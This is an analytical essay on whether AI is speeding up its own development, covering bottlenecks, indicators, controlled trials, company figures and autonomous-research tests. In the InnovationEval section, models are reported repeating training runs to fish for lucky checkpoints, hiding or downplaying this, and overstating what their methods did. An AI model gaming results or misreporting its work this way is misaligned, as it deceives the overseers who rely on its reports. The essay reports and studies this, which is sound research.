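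Testing also takes time. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of research on self-improving AI, points out that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily make the next generation arrive sooner, and that checking each new system may take more resources than checking the last.

### Tasks that resist automation

If AI can do everything in AI research except choose which projects to pursue, people will have to choose them, and the rest of the research may have to wait for their decisions. Thorstad uses the same reasoning as Amdahl's law to argue that a single such bottleneck would hold back the whole process.

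In Tadepalli's model, progress accelerates only if AI gets more efficient fast enough (the condition on *r*) and the share of tasks that only people can do falls fast enough. Tadepalli estimates this share from METR's time horizons, assuming that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. Each doubling of the horizon then removes about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. After five doublings, about 1 per cent of the original human work would remain.

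On Tadepalli's central estimate, the share falls faster than it needs to, so efficiency is more likely to be the problem. Both requirements held in 49 per cent of simulations that used the range of published data. Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion, and the model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training.

In this model, the share of the work done by people keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and AI progress can still keep accelerating. An intelligence explosion therefore doesn't require full automation, and full automation wouldn't guarantee one either.

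The model also assumes that the tasks still left to people differ from the tasks AI can already do mainly in length. If AI could do very long projects but never learned to recognise important questions, people would still have to identify them.

### Chips and energy

The software loop can run on existing chips and power stations, so a shortage of new ones would not stop it from starting. New chips would help it continue by running more AI researchers and experiments. According to figures in Cunningham and colleagues, the world's stock of AI chips is growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year, and the compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

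Companies that sell better AI can fund part of this growth by spending the revenue on more chips. But the growth can't continue at this rate for long. If annual spending on AI hardware were $1 trillion and doubled every year, it would exceed the world economy's current annual output in about seven years.

Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. Chips are also getting harder to improve. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, that packing them more tightly makes chips harder to cool, and that a new chip factory costs billions of dollars.

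### Thorstad's case against rapid self-improvement

Thorstad rejects the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become far more intelligent than people. He points to the dwindling supply of easy ideas, bottlenecks and physical limits. He also argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, which he thinks its supporters have not provided.

Chalmers, for example, assumes that a more intelligent designer can always build a proportionately more intelligent machine. He supports this by comparing Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person. Thorstad replies that one example from the beginning of computing, when easy discoveries were plentiful, is weak evidence of what will happen after many rounds of improvement. The effort devoted to chips had also grown enormously, whereas the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed that machines had been improving rapidly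 with constant effort.

These are good objections to both arguments. More recent work doesn't depend on either assumption, because the equation for *A* allows for ideas getting harder to find and researchers estimate the effect from data. The estimates are poor, but they are the kind of evidence Thorstad found missing in 2022, and several are above 1.

His other reason is that intelligence seems to grow much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33-millionfold between 1972 and 2022, but it would be odd to say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in Elo ratings, the standard measure of players' strength.

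Ord points out that the Elo scale is logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by about ten, so the same chess programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of winning. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence. This weakens Thorstad's argument and, equally, any claim that AI's intelligence is growing exponentially.

Measuring software by its efficiency avoids the problem, because twice as many copies of a model can do twice as much work however we define intelligence. But more copies are not always a good substitute for a better model. Ho and Whitfill note that an infinite number of copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would probably change very little.

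Thorstad's case is strongest against confident predictions of an intelligence explosion. He accepts, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence, and his argument doesn't imply that people would have to keep doing AI research. If he is right about the pace, AI might take many decades, rather than a few years, to remove the other barriers to full automation.

### Which limits would keep people at work

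Most of these limits would slow AI researchers down without giving people anything to do.

| Limit | Would it keep people in the loop? |
|---|---|
| Ideas getting harder to find | No, because they get harder for people too |
| Too little compute for experiments | Only if human thinking is cheaper than the compute AI needs to think |
| Long training runs | No, because waiting isn't work |
| Tasks that resist automation | Yes, until AI can do them |
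| Too few chips or too little energy | Yes, while people are needed to build factories and power stations |

A shortage of compute could keep human researchers at work because they think without using chips, which leaves more chips for experiments. This advantage would probably be small. Chan and colleagues count 500,000 tokens as a researcher's day, which would cost $10 at $20 per million tokens.

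AI might do all the research on AI software long before it could replace the millions of people who do the mining, construction and manufacturing that its hardware depends on. Replacing them would take robots, which better AI software could help to control.

Faster progress in AI research might also do little to solve other problems. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help AI improve its own software from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. AI might become extremely good at making training more efficient, where it can test each idea quickly, while remaining mediocre at medicine or government. But the gains could spread if AI found a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, since good data are scarce in fields such as medicine.

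## What would count as evidence that AI builds and improves its own technology

An announcement that AI is building AI could mean that a company's engineers use a coding assistant, or that one model has designed the next without anyone's help. Engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, so only the second would be new. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), based on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held in July 2025, reports that some observers see AI companies' use of AI as the start of an intelligence explosion, while others find it about as remarkable as the switch from paper to spreadsheets.

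### Five claims

The table lists five claims about AI's part in AI research, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI is a tool in AI research | Researchers get more done with AI than without it | Researchers use AI all day and enjoy it, but get no more done |
| 2. AI completes research tasks it is given | Independent experts accept its work on new tasks | The answers were in its training data, or people repaired its mistakes |
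| 3. AI leads whole projects | Starting from a broad aim, AI chooses the question, plans the experiments and reaches a conclusion that holds up when others repeat the work | People chose a promising question, or published one lucky success out of many attempts |
| 4. AI produces a better successor without human help | The new model beats the old one on tests that neither has seen, and extra compute doesn't explain the gain | The company used more compute, or people made the important decisions |
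| 5. The successor is better at making the next one | From the same starting point and with the same compute, the successor makes a bigger improvement than its predecessor does | More compute or staff made every generation's work go faster |

The main difference between completing a task and leading a project is who makes the choices. If a researcher asks an agent to test whether removing duplicate documents from the training data would help, the agent is completing a task, however well it runs the experiment. It is leading a project if the researcher asks only for a model that makes fewer factual mistakes and the agent decides to investigate duplicates.

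*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that comes close to this. AI models had to invent a training method as good as one people had recently published, which the models had never seen. In the human method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The best attempt achieved only 15 per cent of the human method's gain. The models' write-ups also overstated what they had done, so an AI's report of its success is not good evidence.

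An AI can also appear to have improved a model by luck. Suppose it tries 100 changes, none of which affects the model's ability, and chance typically moves each test score by about a point up or down. The best of the 100 versions will appear to be about 2.5 points better than the original. Testing that version again on new questions would reveal the mistake.

Toner and colleagues arrange the work of AI research in order of difficulty: engineering, running experiments, having ideas, and setting strategy. They knew of no standard tests for the last two. AI research can't be fully automated until AI can do both, but evidence that it can may appear only shortly before full automation. They suggest watching how long AI takes to get from each kind of work to the next.

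"Without human help" also needs a definition, because every model learns from human writing and runs on chips that people helped make. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that any claim of autonomous self-improvement has to specify where people are involved and how much. A clear rule would be that people can do anything before the AI starts work, but can't contribute to the research afterwards.

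Some writers define recursive self-improvement as the full automation of AI research, as the UK's AI Security Institute does in its *Technical primer*. But research can be fully automated without accelerating, and can accelerate while people still take part, so evidence that people have left the process is not evidence that it is speeding up. Genewein and colleagues think weak self-improvement loops that still involve people arguably exist already.

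### What improved, and why

An AI can improve an answer, the program around a model, or the model itself. If an agent rewrites a piece of code 50 times and keeps the fastest version, it has improved the code but not itself. If it changes the program around its model so that it takes notes, it may do better at long tasks, but the model is still the same because only training changes a model's parameters.

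Any of the three can be useful, but none is recursive unless it makes the AI better at finding further improvements. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of the research, makes the same point about repeated optimisation. It concludes that some systems have improved how they produce later improvements, in limited settings, but no study has yet shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

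Better models also don't show that AI improved them. An AI company usually adds chips, hires more staff and uses more AI every year. If its models improve twice as fast as before, any of these could be the cause.

Extra compute can even make old research look like new progress. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison of the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs with 30 times as much compute. A company that only built bigger models would therefore seem to have found much better methods.

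Access to confidential evidence doesn't fully solve the problem. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) drew on confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, so readers can't check METR's reasoning.

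A single improvement doesn't show whether later ones will be as large. Suppose AI makes its successor 30 per cent more efficient. If each later gain is half the previous one, efficiency will never double, but if every gain is 30 per cent, efficiency will be almost 14 times as high after ten generations.

Ideas get harder to find, so an AI that is better at AI research than its predecessor may still make less progress. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) proposes a "recursive reproduction number". Like the returns to research effort, *r*, this number shows whether progress would amplify itself. Very intelligent AI is not enough to show that an intelligence explosion has begun, because the threshold isn't a particular level of intelligence.

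Genewein and colleagues hope researchers will find "recursive improvement scaling laws", which would predict from early results when self-improvement will level off. To fit such a law, researchers would need to measure several generations of AI systems under the same conditions.

### Indicators from inside AI companies

AI companies often publish the share of their code that AI writes, but it isn't among the 14 measures that Chan and colleagues propose. This share can be high even when people write as much code as before. For example, if a team still writes 10,000 lines a month and agents add 40,000 lines of tests and throwaway scripts, AI writes 80 per cent of the code.

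The share of projects that AI leads would be more informative. Toner and colleagues suggest counting the improvements for which an AI would deserve to be first author. But projects differ in value. If AI leads 90 projects that each cut training costs by 0.1 per cent, and people lead ten that each cut them by 5 per cent, AI leads 90 per cent of the projects, but its projects cut costs by about 9 per cent and people's cut them by about 40 per cent.

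It can also be hard to tell who led a project. A person can appear to be in charge by approving every plan without reading it, or appear to have done nothing after quietly rejecting 19 of an AI's 20 proposals. Chan and colleagues propose asking staff how AI contributed to major decisions, such as starting a large training run, but warn that researchers may play down AI's part to protect their reputations.

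Software could record how researchers spend their time, and a shift from writing code to instructing AI and checking its work would suggest that AI is doing more. But the software would miss ideas that people have on the way home, and the hours spent reviewing an AI's work may understate the concentration it takes. Researchers who hand over half their work will also usually fill the time with other work, so their recorded hours won't fall. The number of researchers is no better a guide, since it could stay high or even rise until automation is nearly complete because the remaining human work becomes more valuable.

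Another proposal is to measure compute as a share of all research spending. This share can rise even if AI does no more of the work. If a company spends $1 billion on staff and $1 billion on compute, a doubling of chip prices would raise the share from 50 to 67 per cent. Chan and colleagues suggest also recording what the compute is used for, since spending on the company's own research agents is better evidence of automation than spending on a bigger training run. They also mention a broader version that would count human labour anywhere in the supply chain. This would come closer to measuring full automation, because people still do much of the work of making chips and building power stations.

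The pace of progress at fixed compute is the best of these indicators for detecting faster research. It measures how much less compute a model needs to reach a given score, but the reduction could come from AI, better data or more researchers. It also doesn't measure the best performance anyone can achieve. The compute needed to score 50 per cent on a test might fall steadily while the highest score stays at 75 per cent.

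Most of these indicators record automation that has already happened. Tests of a new model's abilities give earlier warning but don't show whether anyone uses those abilities. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5, it therefore asked separately whether the model would now greatly speed up Anthropic's research and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model.

Companies collect most of the data themselves, and they have reasons to distort it. Toner and colleagues suggest they might exaggerate automation to attract investors, while Chan and colleagues suggest they might understate it to avoid regulation. Combining indicators helps, because a company's spending, staff time and progress at fixed compute are less likely to all be misleading in the same way. But by Amdahl's law, one task people still do could hold back progress even when every indicator suggests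 nearly complete automation, and automating that task might barely change the indicators.

### METR's trials with programmers

In 2025 METR found reason to distrust what users say about whether AI helps them, though asking them is the simplest way to find out. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 16 programmers and 246 tasks from large software projects on which they had worked for an average of five years. AI use was allowed or forbidden at random for each task. This matters because programmers who choose for themselves may save AI for the tasks where it helps most.

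The programmers expected AI to reduce the time their tasks took by 24 per cent, and afterwards they believed the reduction had been 20 per cent. The tasks actually took 19 per cent longer with AI than without it.

METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers". The trial was small, and AI was already improving quickly. But a survey of the programmers in it would have been wrong even about the direction of the effect.

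Self-reports can also understate how much AI helps, because people who get used to it may stop noticing its help, as Chan and colleagues point out. METR criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey when the company argued in February 2026 that its models posed very little risk of automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that the survey provided little evidence for it, because of its small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still runs its own surveys, which it calls a flawed but useful complement to other evidence, since they are cheap and can cover questions that are otherwise too hard to study (METR 2026).

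In August 2025 METR began a second trial with newer AI tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives the results.

| Group | Average change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 programmers | 19% longer | 2% longer to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 of the same programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

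The second trial probably understates how much AI helped. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent kept some tasks out of the trial because they wanted to use AI for them. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but that AI could finish in two.

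Suppose a programmer has two 20-hour tasks, and AI cuts the first to 2 hours but doesn't speed up the second. The total falls from 40 hours to 22. If the programmer leaves the first task out of the trial, the trial will show no effect.

Programmers had also begun to run several agents at once, or to do something else while an agent worked, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says the data suggest that newer models speed programmers up, but that this kind of trial has become unreliable. As AI becomes more useful, fewer people will agree to work without it, so trials that take it away become less reliable.

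One solution is to withhold only the newest AI from some participants. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make the same training program run faster, and were randomly assigned either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because METR chose the task, participants couldn't hold back tasks they wanted to use AI for. But the pilot covered only one easily measured task, and it compared two models rather than work with and without AI.

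To test whether AI can do research alone, Chan and colleagues propose comparing people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI on the same research tasks. If AI alone does as well as people with AI, the people add nothing to the results.

### A decisive test

New evidence may not settle the argument unless both sides agree beforehand on what it would mean, because each side can explain away almost any single result. Toner and colleagues give the example of AI models that struggle to use a mouse and keyboard. People who expect slow progress take this as a sign of limited intelligence, while those who expect fast progress blame the software that connects the model to the computer.

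A good test would compare successive generations of AI under the same conditions. It could work like this:

1. A company freezes a model, Generation 1, and gives copies of it a fixed amount of compute and three months to produce a better model. People keep the machines running and can stop the experiment if it becomes dangerous, but they don't suggest ideas, write code, supply data or choose among the results.
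2. In a control group, nobody does any research. The company spends the same total compute on training Generation 1 further with its existing methods.
3. Outside examiners compare the results on private tests, including kinds of work that the copies didn't train for. If the copies' models are better than the control group's, one of them, picked at random, becomes Generation 2.
4. Generation 1 and Generation 2 then separately try to improve Generation 2. Both start with the same files and research notes, get the same compute, and can't see each other's work.

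The control group separates the value of AI's research from the value of extra compute. In the last step, both generations face the same problem, so a difference in their results reflects the skill of the researcher rather than the difficulty of the problem. If Generation 2 needs less compute per copy, it can run more copies with the same total compute, and that advantage should count. The computers should have no internet connection, for safety and so that the copies can't look up methods that people have published since the test began.

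| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The copies' models are no better than the control group's | Generation 1 can't produce a better successor without help, at this budget |
| They are better, but Generation 2 is no better than Generation 1 at improving Generation 2 | AI can produce a better successor, but the improvement isn't recursive |
| Generation 2 produces a better model than Generation 1 does | The improvement is recursive for at least one generation |

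Each group needs several runs, because research depends partly on luck. If the true difference between two groups is as large as the typical variation between runs, each group needs about 17 runs for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. If the difference is twice as large, six runs per group are enough.

The test involves four groups, so six runs per group would make 24 runs. If the copies improve a finished model with further training, and each run costs $5 million, the 24 runs would cost $120 million. With 17 runs per group, the total would be $340 million. If every run meant training a leading model from scratch for, say, $500 million, 24 runs would cost $12 billion. A company would almost certainly choose the cheaper kind of run, so the result might not apply to methods that only work at the largest scale.

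To show that progress was accelerating, the company would have to repeat the test with later generations and find that the gains grew, or came faster, without extra compute. Even the best result from a single test would not show this.

The claim of recursive self-improvement would fail the test if Generation 2 did no better than Generation 1 at the last step, in enough runs to detect a difference both sides had agreed would matter. One failure couldn't rule out supporters' claim that the next model will succeed, but that claim would become much harder to believe if model after model got better at other work and still failed the test.

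## How much of AI development AI now does

No AI company has published the results of a test like that. The evidence consists of the companies' own figures, one detailed outside assessment, and experiments on whether AI can do research by itself. This evidence strongly supports the two weakest of the five claims, that AI is a useful tool in AI research and that it completes research tasks people give it. The evidence that AI can lead whole projects is mixed, and there is hardly any evidence that it can build a better successor alone.

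### Code and judgement at Anthropic

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that June. Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the figure was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leaders put Claude's share at 90 per cent or more if scripts and experimental code are included.

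The typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Some of the code is also for jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic probably wouldn't have paid anyone to do it, so the fixes didn't save the company four years of work.

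Kwa (2026), of METR, calculated that coding agents must have more than doubled the productivity of Anthropic's researchers, if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. The result depends heavily on that assumption, because agents that write twice as many lines for the same job would look twice as productive. Others at METR disagree with Kwa.

A more informative measure is the share of research and engineering work that Claude completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's own figures, which show that this share rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. This is good evidence that AI completes tasks. The 26 per cent may also include some whole projects, depending on how much the supervisors had already decided. People still did or closely directed the other 74 per cent.

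Anthropic also tested Claude's research judgement on 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. Claude saw only the work up to that moment and suggested what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, won 51 per cent of the time. By April, Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's best model, won 64 per cent.

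These were moments when researchers had chosen badly. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 per cent of the time. If both rates hold generally, Mythos Preview's suggestions would be better than researchers' choices more than half the time only if researchers chose badly in more than two-thirds of their decisions. If researchers chose badly in one decision in ten, its suggestions would be better about 24 per cent of the time.

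Claude does much better when the goal is fixed. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up a program that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. AI is now far better than people at this narrow task, but the starting program leaves a lot of room for improvement, so Anthropic warns against expecting similar gains in real training.

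### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". The term means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of agents' work for every day of human work, so AI's share of the hours was about 76 per cent. But an agent's hour isn't equivalent to a person's, because an agent may do a day's work in an hour or spend the hour on a dead end. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the typical researcher used more than $600 of AI a day, and the top tenth by usage more than $7,000.

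Agents have replaced some human help. Several OpenAI teams held regular sessions to help researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team has stopped holding the sessions so that it can work on other improvements. The number of experiments per researcher also reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though the company had much more compute by then.

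Humans still provide most of the direction. Over six months, they intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days. OpenAI itself expects overall progress to speed up by less than the growth in its counts of code and experiments.

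### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind uses AI as widely, but reported no significant speed-up in its progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, from October 2026, AI wrote most of the company's production code, but the company's internal index of AI capabilities kept rising at a steady rate. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and more investment in the organisation.

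Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the company's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. According to *The News International*, he called recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in recent gains. The two accounts could both be true, because AI could help a great deal with each model while progress stays on trend if ideas are getting harder to find. The newspaper's headline is also about faster releases, which don't always mean faster progress, since a company could release four small updates a year instead of two large ones. An interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend, and neither account shows more than that AI is a useful tool.

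Google's figures help in interpreting other companies' figures. If AI can write most of a company's code without visibly speeding up its progress, Anthropic's 80 per cent figure is not evidence of a speed-up either.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best evidence about Anthropic's pace comes from METR, an outside organization whose staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the team's size as about two and a half full-time people. The team held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

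METR measured progress on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

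Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's older models may have been better than their scores indicated, which would make the recent rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other companies do, in which case the comparison would understate its progress.

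The estimate also depends on whether it includes unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. Anthropic's internal models make that reading much harder to defend, and adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Whether there was a single jump or a change of pace matters because one large jump could come from one good idea, and would then be weak evidence about the next year.

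METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration.

The pace of progress has nearly doubled before for other reasons. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, when AI did far less of the research. That change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and with companies' greater use of reinforcement learning. A doubling therefore does not by itself show that AI caused it. METR's case for AI's role depends on what it saw inside Anthropic, most of which Anthropic redacted. According to METR, Anthropic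 said it aimed to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

Anthropic had reasons to welcome the finding, since evidence of fast progress could impress investors and strengthen the case for a slowdown. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive was calling on the industry to slow down (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press).

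But Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious than METR's. In August it reported that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the same report, which METR read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the speedup might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

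The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. The company crosses it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) interprets METR's findings as showing that it already has. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had crossed an early warning threshold, though it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

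If METR is right, AI is a very powerful tool at Anthropic. The finding doesn't show that AI leads the research, because people could have chosen every project even in a year when the work went twice as fast. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, so Anthropic's models may have improved less at messier work.

### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra calculates that AI would have to speed up researchers much more than twofold to double the overall pace of progress. AI models improve partly because companies find better methods and partly because they use more training compute. If each has supplied half of past progress, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the overall pace to double.

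Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes these matter equally, so progress on methods grows with the square root of each. With no extra compute for experiments, researchers would have to work nine times as fast to find better methods three times as fast.

The table repeats the calculation for METR's two estimates, counting only the 80 per cent of the acceleration that METR attributes to AI.

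| Case | Overall pace due to AI | Pace of finding methods | Pace of researchers' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI doubles the pace | 2.0 times | 3.0 times | 9.0 times |
| 80% of METR's main estimate (1.9) | 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 5.8 times |
| 80% of its estimate with all developers (1.4) | 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |

Cotra estimates about ten, because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. She is very uncertain, since fairly small changes in the estimated pace make a large difference to how much AI must be helping each researcher, as the table shows.

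Staff reports vary just as widely. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they would without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Cotra writes that by November, staff were informally reporting a factor of about 12.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* says that a fourfold gain would leave Anthropic as well off as if its technical staff had no AI but could fit four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, into every hour. The article calls this very unlikely. METR's main estimate implies an even larger gain under Cotra's assumptions. Either AI helps researchers far more than sceptics thought, or something in the chain of estimates is wrong.

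Estimates also depend on whether people are asked about speed or value. In METR's survey of AI users, the median respondent said that AI made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR had expected speed to rise more than value. Tasks that AI makes easy often weren't worth doing before. The programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, so none of these reports can confirm Cotra's calculation.

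### Inventing a method alone

In Epoch AI's InnovationEval, models worked without human researchers to try to match a method they had never seen. Owen and Bye report that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each got 3,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one specialised AI chip for about four months, and no internet access. Each had to invent a method for further training a finished model, and it had to beat a strong existing one. The human method used for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO).

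Fable 5 found nothing that improved performance. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain, but its method made training much slower. That figure fell to 15 per cent after Epoch allowed for the extra time and excluded gains from practices the rules didn't allow. Even that smaller gain seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs so that a lucky one would make a useless method look good. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its report, and Sol didn't mention its own at all. Both also described at length new mechanisms that did little. A company that used such agents unsupervised would have to check everything they reported.

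Newer models came out before Epoch had finished writing up the results. Their training data probably included descriptions of SDPO, so testing them could no longer show whether they would have invented it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, and it searched the files it had been given for the method's name. Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly. Neither matched the original. Having access to the idea was evidently not enough, so AI models still have difficulty carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them.

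The test is hard for AI because it uses SDPO, a published success, as the comparison. Human researchers try many ideas that never appear in a paper, and most researchers would probably also fail to match a selected success with a single compute budget. The test also covers only one method. It is good evidence that these models could not reliably make such an advance alone, but it doesn't show how far they are from an ordinary researcher.

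Kirgis and colleagues tried something similar in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), with two research questions whose answers had not been published, so the agents could not have memorised them. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions are a very small sample, though, and those researchers may have preferred their own approaches. The result fits OpenAI's description of an intern, which can do the work of a study but needs someone else to decide what the study should show.

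### Where AI has done better

Anthropic's Claude agents did much better than two researchers on a problem in AI safety: whether a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. In a hypothetical example, the weak model scores 60 on a test and the strong model would score 80 after training on correct answers. The aim is to get the strong model as close to 80 as possible using only the weak model's answers. The researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week, which in this example would mean a score of 64.6. The agents, which shared their findings with one another, closed 97 per cent, which would mean a score of 79.4.

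The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute. They thought of the hypotheses and designed every experiment, so this comes closer to leading a project than anything in InnovationEval. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the result didn't carry over cleanly to models of the size companies sell. The agents could also check their score repeatedly, and they were compared with what two people did in a week, which is an easier standard than a successful published paper.

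The AI Scientist went further towards doing a whole study, although it used much older models. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research*, describe a system that works through these steps:

1. It proposes research ideas and discards those too close to existing papers.
2. It writes code, runs experiments and decides which results to follow up.
3. It writes the paper, including the graphs and references.
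4. It reviews the paper.

In 2025, with the organisers' permission, the team submitted three AI-generated papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from AI, but not which ones. One of the three papers, which reported a negative result, scored 6.33 out of 10. The team withdrew it, as planned, but the workshop would probably have accepted it otherwise.

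The workshop accepted about 70 per cent of submissions. At that rate, the chance that at least one of three ordinary submissions would be accepted is 97 per cent, so getting one of three accepted is not a demanding test. The team judged none of the papers good enough for the main conference. People also selected the most promising results at each stage, although they did not change the papers. The AI Scientist therefore showed that AI can take a study from idea to paper, but not that it can judge which studies are worth finishing.

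Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, has directly improved how AI is made. Its language model proposes changes to a program, an automatic test scores each new version, and the best versions become starting points for more changes. Novikov and colleagues (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve made a calculation used in training Google's Gemini models 23 per cent faster, which shortened total training time by 1 per cent. Amdahl's law implies that the calculation took only about 5 per cent of the training time.

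AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so Gemini helped to shorten the training of its successors. This feedback loop is weak, because engineers chose the calculation and supplied the test, and a 1 per cent saving in training time does very little to help the next model find further savings.

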